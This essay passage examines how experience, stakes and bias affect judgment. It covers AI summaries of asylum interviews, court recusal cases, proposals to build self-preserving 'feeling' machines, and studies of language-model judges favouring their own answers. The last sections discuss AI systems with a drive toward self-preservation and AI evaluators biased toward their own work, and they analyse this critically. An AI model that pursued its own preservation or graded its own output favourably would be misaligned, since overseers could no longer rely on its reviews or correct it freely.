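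The later check is weakest on omissions, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence yet omit the threat that made someone flee. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the specialists score each summary for relevance, which covers whether it leaves out the most important facts, but that a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail.

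Software that summarizes asylum claims could introduce hermeneutical injustice without anyone noticing. If it has learned which facts usually matter, it is most likely to drop facts whose importance the law has yet to recognize. The Refugee Convention, for example, protects people from persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group", but does not mention sex. In 1999 Britain's highest court accepted that two Pakistani women belonged to such a group. Their husbands had falsely accused them of adultery, and Pakistan would not protect them. A summary written a few years earlier might have reduced their stories to a line about family problems.

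Ministers reply that the tool cannot decide a claim and that officials still read all the evidence. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool is only an aid (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. This goes a little too far, because people also read a long document faster when they know what to look for. But officials who read the transcript faster for this reason are looking for what the summary mentioned. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript.

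A summary could also help an applicant by turning hesitant, badly interpreted testimony into the orderly prose that officials tend to believe, hiding a way of speaking that would have counted against the person. The pilot did not establish whether summaries help in this way more often than they leave out something important.

Applicants are the people best able to spot a missing fact, but they can correct only the record of their interview and never see the summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, which campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, notes that the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI. If applicants knew, they might leave out whatever they thought the software would misread. Secrecy prevents this, but it also keeps them from correcting the software's mistakes. In March 2026 a legal opinion commissioned by the group concluded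 that the tools are probably unlawful, and Electronic Immigration Network reports that the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions.

More evidence may follow. The borders inspector is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), and the Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

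### Taking patients' word about their knees

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a five-grade scale that two British researchers published in 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress. A less charitable explanation is exaggeration. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson and colleagues considered a third possibility, that the scale misses some of the damage.

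Researchers trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain each patient had reported, rather than to reproduce doctors' grades. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among knees with the same grade or the same network score. The standard grade accounted for 9 percent of the gap, and the network's score accounted for 43 percent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, comparing knees with the same grade would reduce the gap to about 9.1 points, while comparing knees with the same network score would reduce it to 5.7. Results were similar for patients with less money or education.

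Much of the unexplained pain was therefore linked to something visible in the knee. The patients had been right, and the standard measure had made them look unreliable. Kay and colleagues describe a similar case in Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about discolored, foul-smelling tap water until researchers found high levels of lead.

Radiologists who grade knee X-rays have felt pain, and the network presumably has not. The network still did better at this task because it learned from patients who were in pain, while the radiologists used a scale that did not measure pain. This is a clear case of a system without lived experience correcting a mistake that people with experience kept making, although the system depended entirely on the patients' experience.

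Pierson and colleagues also found that the network's ability to explain the gap depended on having patients of different races and incomes in the training data. A network trained only on white patients might have missed whatever the standard scale misses.

The network could still become a new source of injustice. Its only input is the X-ray, so it takes no account of what the patient says. More than half of the racial gap in pain remains unexplained, and some of that pain may come from nerves or tissue that X-rays do not show. If an insurer treated a low score as proof that a patient was lying, it would be using other patients' testimony to silence this one. Kay and colleagues describe a similar worry about software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argues that such software in effect determines what counts as addiction, leaving the patient little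 room to disagree.

### Whose word sets the standard

The knee study and the dialect studies differ most in whose testimony the systems learned to match. Pierson and colleagues trained their system to match patients' reports, whereas developers train language models to win the approval of raters, whose preferences appear to count against some people's speech. Neither system had a stake in the outcome, and their results differed because their developers rewarded different things.

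The Home Office could not copy the knee study by training software on applicants' accounts. The knee patients gained nothing by overstating their pain to researchers, but asylum applicants have much to gain from being believed, and a minority do lie. Software that took every account as true would approve every claim. Training it on past decisions would teach it to doubt whomever officials have doubted. Appeal decisions might be better to train on, but they are still opinions. Governments rarely find out what happened to the people they sent back, so they have no equivalent of an X-ray or a water test for checking asylum decisions.

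It is more important for the person affected to be able to challenge how a system reached its answer when nobody can check the answer itself. Kay and colleagues cite a prisoner who was refused parole because of a score from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. He gave officials evidence that the score was wrong, but they kept him in prison. He could not show how much difference the error had made because the software's maker kept the formula secret.

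The Home Office could fairly cheaply let each applicant, with a lawyer or interpreter, read the summary of their case and mark what is wrong or missing before an official sees it. Applicants have a strong interest in the result, but that does little harm because anyone can check their corrections against the transcript. It would even help, since few people will look harder for a threat that was left out than the person who received it. The Home Office could also learn from the corrections which facts its software tends to omit, and for which groups of applicants.

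That remedy would not work for dialect prejudice. If software gave an applicant a credibility score of 6 out of 10, but would have given a 7 to someone who told the same story in another dialect, the applicant would find nothing in the file to object to. To detect the bias, someone has to run the same testimony through the system in several dialects and compare the scores, as Törnberg did, and then give applicants the results.

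## How courts handle judges' interests and experience

An asylum applicant who thinks a judge has a personal interest in the case can ask the judge to step aside, which is called recusal. The applicant generally can't object that the judge has never had to flee a country, or that the judge once did. Courts have had to decide which facts about a judge count as bias in cases about money, politics, race, sex and marriage.

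### A judge paid from fines

During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, a village in Ohio, also tried people for breaking the liquor laws. He received court costs on top of his salary, but only from defendants he convicted. One of them, Ed Tumey, appealed. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial is unfair if the judge has a "direct, personal, substantial" interest in convicting the defendant. The mayor made $12 from Tumey's conviction and, as the Court noted in a later case, $696.35 from convictions of this kind.

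The justices considered whether the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position "not to hold the balance nice, clear and true". They did not try to find out whether the money had influenced the mayor. They also thought Tumey deserved an impartial judge even if he was guilty.

A judge may hear a case if his financial link to the fines is weak enough. In 1928 the Court upheld a conviction by another Ohio mayor, whose salary came from a fund that included fines but stayed the same whether he convicted or acquitted. But a judge's stake can be too large even if he gains nothing personally. In 1972, in *Ward v. Monroeville*, the Court ruled against a mayor who took no share of the fines, because he was responsible for the finances of a village that depended on them.

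### Lord Hoffmann and Amnesty International

A commitment to a cause can disqualify a judge too. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, because Spain wanted to try him for crimes including torture. The human rights group Amnesty International joined the case to argue for extradition. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest judges, ruled three to two that Pinochet had no immunity. The problem, according to Statewatch, was that Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, was a director of Amnesty International Charity Ltd, a company that Amnesty controlled.

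In *In re Pinochet* (1999), the House of Lords explained why it had set the ruling aside. The Law Lords applied the principle that nobody may judge their own cause to a judge who promotes a cause together with one of the parties, even if he has no money at stake. Such a link disqualifies the judge automatically, so they did not have to consider how it had affected Hoffmann. According to The Independent, nobody alleged that he was actually biased.

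Seven other Law Lords reheard the case, and six of them decided that Spain could still seek Pinochet's extradition, though on far fewer charges. Hoffmann may therefore have been right on the main question. The rule protects public trust more than accuracy, since outsiders can't tell whether a judge with such a link has put it aside.

When no rule automatically disqualifies a judge, courts apply a test of appearances. In the United States, they ask whether a reasonable person who knew all the facts would question the judge's impartiality. This person is imaginary, like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, so public opinion does not decide the question.

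These rules do not cover many of a judge's personal feelings. Sugarman (2025), in *The Politics of Judicial Decision-Making in the UK's Top Court*, draws on an interview with Lord Steyn, who also voted against Pinochet. Steyn said that the story told by Spain's lawyer strongly influenced him. He had worried that established legal opinion might override his instincts, until the lawyer "clinched it" for him. Sugarman thinks that strong personal preferences showed on both sides of the case. No rule barred Steyn from having such instincts, and one would be hard to write because instincts, unlike directorships, can't be looked up.

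### Objections to who the judge is

In 1974 twelve Black workers were suing a Philadelphia construction union for racial discrimination. The judge, A. Leon Higginbotham, was Black and would decide the case without a jury. While the case was pending, he gave a speech to a mostly Black group of historians in which he criticized two recent Supreme Court decisions on race and said that "we" should look for progress beyond the courts. The union and two employers' associations asked him to step aside.

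Higginbotham (1974), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Local Union 542*, refused to disqualify himself. His speech did not mention the parties, and the relevant statute covered personal bias toward a party rather than a judge's background and associations. He also pointed to Felix Frankfurter, who had helped draft a law on labor disputes and later wrote a leading Supreme Court opinion interpreting it. He argued that if a white judge could hear cases in a field he had studied and campaigned in, a Black scholar of race relations could too. For over a century, Black lawyers had argued almost entirely before white judges without claiming that the judges' race disqualified them. Higginbotham compared the objection to slaveholders' claim that only they, not the people they enslaved, could evaluate slavery.

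The next year Constance Baker Motley, a former civil rights lawyer, faced a similar challenge while hearing a woman's claim that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell discriminated against women in hiring. In *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*, Motley (1975) replied that every judge on her court had a sex and had been a lawyer, often at a distinguished firm, so if such facts were enough for removal, none of them could hear the case.

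Motley's argument shows that a rule disqualifying judges for their backgrounds would be unworkable, but not that backgrounds have no effect on judging. Even her supporters worried about that effect. *Identity Matters* (Brown-Nagin, 2017) quotes a senator who praised her in 1966 for her "great humanitarian instinct" and then added that he had never seen it disturb her judgment.

Both judges ruled on the objections to their own participation, which is awkward in a system built on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Higginbotham had to assume that the facts alleged against him were true, but he still decided whether they were serious enough to disqualify him.

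A different judge handled the challenge to Vaughn Walker, who had struck down Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, in 2010. After retiring, Walker confirmed that he had been in a relationship with a man for ten years. The ban's defenders said they did not object to judges being gay. Windy City Times reported their lawyer's argument that the relationship put Walker in "precisely" the same position as the couples who had sued, because he could now marry too.

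In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, Ware (2011) upheld Walker's ruling on the grounds that Walker would benefit only as any member of the public in his position might, and that nobody knew whether he wanted to marry. A rule that depended on a judge's wish to marry would require courts to measure how strong that wish was. Ware also relied on an earlier Houston voting rights case, in which a Black judge could preside despite belonging to the group of voters whose rights were in dispute.

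Ware's further claim that all Californians had an equal interest in the outcome is hard to believe. A man who had lived with his partner for ten years plausibly had more to gain than a man already married to a woman. A better reply to the ban's defenders is that they thought same-sex marriage would harm marriage in general. If they were right, a married heterosexual judge also had a stake, and removing Walker would not have produced a disinterested judge.

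### What a judge may know about the police

Canada's Supreme Court faced a harder question in 1997, because this time the trial judge had mentioned what she knew. A police officer in Nova Scotia said that a Black youth had run into him with a bicycle while he was arresting the youth's cousin. The youth denied it and said he had only been asking his cousin whether to call his mother, and that the officer had put him in a choke hold. Nobody else testified. Judge Corrine Sparks, who is Black, found the youth credible enough to raise a reasonable doubt and acquitted him.

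The prosecutor had asked why the officer would make up his account. According to the Nova Scotia Courts, Sparks answered that she was not saying he had misled the court, although police officers "have been known to do that in the past". She added that officers do overreact, particularly with non-white groups, and that this officer probably had too, which fit the "prevalent attitude of the day". Two lower courts thought these remarks made her look biased.

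In *R. v. S. (R.D.)*, the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal by six votes to three, but the judges disagreed about Judge Sparks's remarks on the police. Slaw's *Revisiting R v. S. (R.D.), 1997* sets out the opinions. Justices L'Heureux-Dubé and McLachlin thought the remarks showed a proper awareness of local conditions, and two colleagues agreed with their treatment of social context. Justice Cory, joined by one other judge, called the remarks "unfortunate and unnecessary" but thought an informed observer of the whole trial would not have seen bias. Justice Major, writing for the three dissenters, said that Sparks had stereotyped the officer and that "life experience is not a substitute for evidence". Although the acquittal was restored, five of the nine judges warned against judging an officer by a generalization about the police without evidence linking it to him.

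In *Redressing the Imbalances*, Devlin and Pothier accuse the dissenters of drawing a false contrast between evidence and generalizations. Pothier was not neutral, since she had helped argue the youth's appeal, but the criticism is convincing. The prosecutor's question also relied on a generalization, that police officers don't lie without a motive. Sparks knew enough to doubt it, which gave her less reason to prefer the officer's word to the youth's.

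A judge can use experience to recognize that a story is possible, but needs evidence to decide whether it happened. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that this officer had lied because other officers have. The jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* made that kind of mistake when it disbelieved Tom Robinson because of his race. Sparks's remark that the officer had "probably" overreacted came closer to it than her answer to the prosecutor did.

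### A stake or a background

These cases suggest that a stake in the outcome of the particular case disqualifies a judge, but a background does not. Under that rule, the stroke patient's nephew, who would inherit her house, could not decide about her treatment, but the man who once had the same treatment could.

Some cases are less clear. KQED reports that the law professor Vik Amar asked what should have happened if Walker had publicly said he wanted to marry. Ware's argument from uncertainty would have failed, but the argument that much of the public shared Walker's interest would still have held. Courts are much stricter about money than about other benefits. Ware mentions a lawsuit against Chrysler in which an appeals court said the judge had to disclose whether her husband or children owned one of its cars. The right to marry matters more to most people than a claim about a car, but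 ownership is much easier to check.

A judge's past work can also be general experience in one case and a personal stake in another. Ronald Castille, a former prosecutor, could hear murder appeals for years on Pennsylvania's highest court. But in 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he should not have heard Terrance Williams's appeal, because as district attorney he had approved seeking the death penalty against Williams.

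### Juries and close experience

American courts want jury pools to include people with many kinds of experience. In *Ballard v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court dismissed fraud charges against Edna Ballard, who led a religious movement, because officials in southern California had kept women off juries. Justice William Douglas wrote that "a distinct quality is lost if either sex is excluded". In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Court extended the idea to state trials. Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had volunteered in writing, and the 175 people it summoned for the period of Billy Taylor's trial were all men. Although Taylor was a man, he won his appeal because he was entitled to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. The requirement applies to the pool, so the jury itself need not mirror the population.

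Before a trial starts, however, lawyers and judges question potential jurors and often remove those who have experienced something very similar to the alleged crime. In 1991 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial for Pamela Burton, whom a New Mexico jury had convicted of murder. Burton's defense was that her husband had abused her, and one of the jurors had concealed that she was suffering abuse herself. A defendant has reason to want to know this even if the juror's experience resembles her own, because people who endure a hardship can judge others harshly for giving way under it, as the experiments on bullying and unemployment suggest.

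Courts do not always infer bias from an experience similar to the one at issue in a case. After a jury convicted Ghislaine Maxwell of sex trafficking in 2021, one juror told reporters that he had survived sexual abuse as a child and had talked about it during deliberations. He had not mentioned the abuse on his jury questionnaire. Judge Alison Nathan found that he had made an honest mistake and could be fair, and she refused to order a new trial.

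A juror who explains to the others how abuse affects memory is in effect giving expert testimony that the defense cannot cross-examine. This is a reason for caution even if the juror is right. Judges who rely on their own experience can say so in their reasons, as Sparks did, but American jurors normally give no reasons.

Removing people for their experiences can also make a jury less representative of the community. Lawyers may not exclude jurors because of their race, but for years they could exclude people who distrusted the police or had a bad encounter with them. In many places, those people are disproportionately Black. In 2018, Washington State's highest court adopted a rule that presumes these reasons for excluding a juror are invalid.

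### The "wise Latina" speech

In a 2001 lecture, Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, said she was not sure she agreed with the saying that a wise old man and a wise old woman will reach the same conclusion. She hoped that a wise Latina woman, with the richness of her experience, would "more often than not reach a better conclusion" than a white man who had not lived that life.

When President Obama nominated Sonia Sotomayor to the Supreme Court in 2009, critics called her "wise Latina" line prejudice. They said that a white man who claimed the same advantage for white men would have had to withdraw. Weinberg and Nielsen's *Examining Empathy* quotes an attack on empathy in judging from her confirmation hearing: "whatever it is, it is not law". Senator Jeff Sessions, the leading Republican on the committee, argued that empathy for one side is always prejudice against the other. Sotomayor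 told the senators that her line had been a rhetorical flourish that fell flat, and that no ethnic, racial or gender group has an advantage in sound judging.

Sessions confused understanding someone with siding with them. A judge can understand why a tenant stopped paying rent and still rule for the landlord. The objection to Sotomayor's comparison is stronger, because she had little evidence for her empirical claim that some judges' experience generally leads them to better conclusions.

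Much of the lecture was more careful. Sotomayor acknowledged that nine white men had decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, which outlawed segregated schools, so she did not think experience was necessary for a just ruling. She also said that "personal experiences affect the facts that judges choose to see". This claim is about what judges notice, and it is what Tilton's account of marginalized people's advantages would lead one to expect. It could be true even if judges of every background are equally good at weighing the facts once somebody has pointed them out.

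### Whether experience changes rulings

The effect of a judge's background is hard to measure because judges with different backgrounds also differ in age, politics and the courts they sit on. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, came closer to an experiment by comparing judges with the same number of children, among whom chance largely determines who has daughters. In about 2,500 votes on gender issues by 224 judges on the U.S. Courts of Appeals, judges with at least one daughter voted in a more feminist direction than judges who had only sons. Republican judges accounted for most of the effect.

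Above the Law reports that the proportion of feminist votes increases by 7 percent when a judge has at least one daughter, and by 16 percent when a judge has one daughter rather than one son. One weakness of the design is that some parents keep having children until they have a son, so differences between families of the same size may not be due to chance alone. In a related study, the economist Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that members of Congress with daughters voted more liberally on women's issues, but Mia Costa and colleagues found no clear effect in more recent Congresses.

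Even if the effect is real, it might not come from learning. A father may learn from his daughter about discrimination he used to miss, but he could also cast the same votes because he wants the law to favor women for her benefit, which is closer to a stake.

Professional experience also seems to matter. In a 1962 study of American high courts, the political scientist Stuart Nagel found that former prosecutors sided with the defense less often than their colleagues. More recently, Allison Harris and Maya Sen found that federal judges who had worked as public defenders were less likely to send defendants to prison. But lawyers choose these careers, so some of the difference may have existed before they took their first case. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found in 1995 that a judge's background predicted very little in ordinary civil rights and prisoners' cases.

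None of these studies shows that experience makes rulings better. If one judge imprisons defendants and another releases similar ones, at least one judge is probably making mistakes, but the studies don't show which. Former public defenders may know how much damage a short prison sentence does to a family, or they may have spent too long hearing only the defendant's side. To find out, researchers would need an independent measure of the right answer, such as whether released defendants commit new crimes, and even that wouldn't show whether the sentence was deserved.

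### Combining judges

Courts can give different parts of a case to different people, so they do not need to identify one ideal judge. Appeals judges usually sit in panels of three or more, where one judge can tell the others what they have missed. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared male and female appeals judges in 13 areas of law. They found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where women ruled for the person claiming discrimination about 10 percentage points more often. Men also did so more often when a woman sat on the panel with them. The men may have learned from her, deferred to her, or traded votes.

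A 2009 case illustrates the more hopeful explanation. School officials in Arizona had strip-searched Savana Redding, a 13-year-old, for painkillers. At the Supreme Court hearing, some of the male justices seemed to find this little worse than changing for gym. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the Court, told a reporter that her colleagues "have never been a 13-year-old girl". Eight of the nine justices, seven of them men, found the search unconstitutional. Nobody outside the Court knows whether Ginsburg persuaded them, but the ruling shows that men could recognize the harm without having been through it.

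Some evidence suggests that racially mixed juries reason better. The psychologist Samuel Sommers (2006) had 200 people deliberate in six-person mock juries about a Black defendant. Juries with both white and Black members deliberated longer, discussed more of the facts and made fewer factual errors than all-white juries. White members of the mixed juries also made fewer errors, so the improvement did not come only from Black members' contributions.

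In an appeal, judges who did not see the trial review the decisions of a judge who did. Fasciale (2024), a New Jersey judge who has worked at both levels, writes that a trial judge develops a "feel" for a case that the written record doesn't convey, and that appeals judges who have run trials know when to respect it. This feel may be worth less than judges believe. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people told lies from truth only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Appeals judges who have only the transcript can't observe how a witness behaves, so they also can't be misled by a witness's nervousness.

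Written reasons let other people check how a judge used experience. Because Sparks said what she knew about the police, judges on three higher courts could examine whether she had used it fairly. This scrutiny also gives judges an incentive to keep quiet. Sparks's remarks led to years of appeals, while a judge who silently assumed that police officers tell the truth would have left nothing in the record to challenge.

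## Whether real stakes would improve an AI's judgment

Courts remove judges who stand to gain from a case, but their replacements are still vulnerable to injury and death. Some researchers want to give AI systems this kind of vulnerability because they think it would make machines care what happens to people. It is unclear whether it would also improve their judgment.

The software that advises the stroke patient's doctors could have a stake in several ways. If the hospital cut its computing power whenever an expensive treatment went ahead, it would have a stake in her case. If the hospital replaced it after too many wrong predictions, it would face a penalty for error. If it controlled a robot body that could wear out or break, it could be harmed regardless of what happened to her. The proposals for caring machines mostly concern this last kind of stake, while much of the evidence concerns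 rewards and penalties.

### Machines with something to protect

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as engineers often do, leaves open the question "whose goals?" They think an intelligent machine should first try to preserve itself, as living things do through homeostasis. In creatures with minds, they argue, feelings express how well the body is doing and help guide behavior. A machine that had to regulate its own condition might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and with it a reason to care about what it does. They suggest building such machines with soft robotics, whose flexible materials can carry damage sensors. Genetic Literacy Project quotes their hope that a robot concerned with its survival would have "organically discovered" goals and values.

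In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a version in which programmers label some internal variables the system's "integrity" or "health" and have the system keep them balanced. Undesired actions upset the balance and good actions restore it. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which actions were undesired, so the values in this version would come from the programmers.

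Telling a chatbot that a mistake will get it shut down does not give it this kind of stake. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) points out that a model can ignore a sentence about running out of power, and later text can contradict that sentence, but an empty battery stops the machine whatever anyone writes.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that artificial vulnerability is necessary for safety. They say most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to work out what people feel and to act sympathetically, but leaves out feeling itself. They think this encourages sociopathic behavior, since human sociopaths can also read emotions without being moved by them.

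The comparison with sociopaths also counts against the proposal. Human sociopaths can be injured and will die, and Crable notes that they at least fear what might happen to themselves. They still don't care about others, so a capacity to be harmed is not enough to make an agent care about anyone else.

### From self-preservation to concern for others

Christov-Moore, Arthur Juliani and others, including Damasio, try to explain how an agent could get from one to the other in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

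1. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its senses, its limbs and its ability to choose.
2. Some damage is irreversible. An agent that is to last must therefore keep many future options open and stay able to influence which of them comes about, which they call empowerment.
3. Other agents can open up or close off those options, so it has to learn what they need and what they are likely to do.
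4. Over a long period, cooperation usually leaves everyone with more options than conflict does.
5. So the agent will come to protect other agents' ability to act, and may treat reliable partners as part of itself.

The argument gives a good reason to expect that a vulnerable agent would learn about others, but an agent can understand others without protecting them. A kidnapper, for example, has to know how long his hostage can go without water. The step from understanding others to protecting them depends on the claim about cooperation, which Christov-Moore and his coauthors limit to settings where agents depend on one another enough.

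A surgeon and a nurse depend on each other in this way, but the stroke patient can neither help the software nor get in its way, and her care uses beds and staff that could go to people who can. An agent that valued others only for the options they provided would have a reason to let her die. It is also unlikely to treat her as part of itself, because in this account an agent extends its self to others who coordinate with it reliably, and she cannot even signal.

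To cover people who are of no use to the agent, the argument must also assume that the agent will care about some others whether or not they are useful to it. Human parents care for babies who are of no use to them for years, but evolution favored such parents because babies carry their genes. A robot whose only need was to keep its battery charged would not develop that concern from that need.

Man and Damasio seem to have seen the gap. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes them as saying that feeling robots would not be dangerous provided they also knew about the feelings of others. They suggest two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. According to ScienceAlert, they expect robots that get better at feeling to get better at empathy too. Man later tested a simple version of this idea, and the result suggests that knowing about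 another's need is not enough.

### Two agents and one food supply

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

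The Possessor learns by reward, and the reward is a fall in its "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the state it is built to prefer. The later version of the study, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gives the values. The drive is about 0.05 when the Possessor's energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

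*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, the Possessor's expected drive after one step is as follows (lower is better).

| | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Coupled | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An uncoupled Possessor does better by eating, because passing the food leaves it with a one-in-ten chance of losing energy and gives it nothing in return. Seeing that the Partner is starving changes neither the risk nor the return. A coupled Possessor does much better by passing, because the Partner's hunger counts as partly its own.

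After training, uncoupled Possessors hardly ever shared food, even when they could observe the Partner's energy, and the runs stayed short. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive. Those that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food more often when the Partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man got similar results in a corridor, where the Possessor had to carry the food to the Partner, and in an open field, where an accident could immobilize either agent so that it needed the other to feed it.

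The uncoupled Possessor's failure to share counts against the argument from cooperation. If the Partner starved, the run ended for both agents, so the Possessor's future depended on the Partner. The Possessor still did not learn to feed it, presumably because its reward depended only on changes in its own energy. Christov-Moore and his coauthors could answer that these agents are far too simple to work out their long-term interests. But they cite the simulation and accept that care emerged only when the Partner's needs became part of the Possessor's drive.

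They also cite a simulation in which an agent, without being told to help, gave up some of its own freedom of action so that its pet could move about more. But it did this when its designers had it track the pet's states as well as its own, which again seems to be a way of making the pet's condition part of what the agent pursues.

In both simulations, then, the designers built in a link to the other agent. Yoshida and Man set its weight at 0.5. A weight of zero would have produced an agent with just as much to lose but no concern for the Partner. They did not test the opposite case, an agent with no needs of its own that is rewarded for keeping the Partner fed. Such an agent would probably share at least as well, since it would never have to choose between its own energy and the Partner's. If so, the link would explain the sharing, and the vulnerability would add little.

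Vulnerability did help in one part of the 2025 version, where the Possessor could no longer observe the Partner's energy directly and saw only an "expression", a list of five numbers that varied with that energy. The Possessor learned to interpret expressions by matching its own with its own energy, then applied this to the Partner. In the corridor, coupled agents with this training kept both the Possessor and the Partner alive for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that read the expressions but were not coupled. Coupled agents without the training averaged about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, though the results varied widely.

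This is a small working model of how someone might use their own distress to understand another's. It works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing their energy levels. A robot whose worst experience was a failing battery would lack this shared basis for understanding a patient who lies awake afraid of the next injection.

### What large rewards do to human error

Having something to gain or lose might at least make a judge think harder. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason better when a correct answer is worth a lot to them. In the study, 1,236 college students in Nairobi worked on problems that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn up to $1.30 for correct answers, while others could earn $130, more than most of them had to live on for a month.

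One problem was to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in a screening. One percent of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6 percent of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without cancer. The probability is therefore 8 out of 103, or just under 8 percent. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the cancer is.

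Students who could win the large sum spent about 40 percent longer on the problems. In five of the six tasks, however, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students who could win only the small sum, and across the tasks they still got between 40 and 90 percent of the answers wrong. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers, including professional economists, to predict the results. The researchers expected, on average, that the larger reward would improve performance by about 25 percent.

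The exception was a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and a second look is often enough to correct it. Large rewards improved scores on these by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Enke and colleagues suggest that money makes people less likely to go with their first intuition, but doesn't help if they don't know how to solve the problem.

If the students' results carry over to judging harm, penalties should help people most with noticing relevant facts. A doctor who fears making a mistake may reread the chart and find a nurse's remark that the patient cries when strangers wash her. Penalties may help less with weighing those facts, which takes a method as well as effort. The comparison is loose because the students' problems had correct answers and involved no one else's suffering, and because people may react differently to losing a career than to missing a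 bonus.

Larger stakes can also make things worse. In a 2009 study by the economist Dan Ariely and others, people offered very large rewards often did worse at games of skill and memory than people offered small ones. Enke and colleagues also mention bargaining experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject insulting offers when the sums are small, but act more selfishly when the sums are large.

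A hospital can get the extra effort from a language model without giving it anything to lose, simply by allowing it more computing time.

### Models that favor their own answers

A judge can favor its own side even when it gains nothing by doing so. Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models comparing summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own. The better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the stronger this preference was.

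This finding needed a control, since a model may prefer its own answer because it is better. Researchers addressed this by examining cases where the model's answer was worse. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize a good solution, and so may pick a bad answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often a model chose its own inferior answer with how often it chose an equally inferior answer by another model.

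Across repetitions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers 35.3 percent of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than it favored other models' wrong answers.

Some models did have a real bias toward their own answers. On a set of open-ended requests, a small Gemma 2 model favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points more than other models' inferior answers. On the same requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models tested showed no such bias, but it rose from 4.9 points in a medium-sized model to 11.9 in the largest. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are a reason to test newer models but can't be used to estimate how biased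 those are.

Models may also favor AI writing in general. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and research papers based on descriptions written by people or by AI. The models picked the items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reexamined the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over other models' writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judging model's own work or someone else's can also bias its verdict in either direction.

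None of these models had anything to gain. Their bias resembles a habit, like the preference for whichever answer comes first, which *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also discusses. But it can do the same damage as self-interest. If one copy of a model drafted the stroke patient's treatment plan and another copy reviewed it, the model would in effect be judging its own work, which courts forbid human judges to do. Using another company's model as the reviewer would remove any preference for its own work, but not a shared preference for AI writing, which could put a daughter's handwritten letter at a disadvantage against an insurer's AI-written report.

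Giving models real stakes would probably make this problem worse. A model that slightly prefers its own answers would then also have a reason to defend them.

### When a judge has to protect itself

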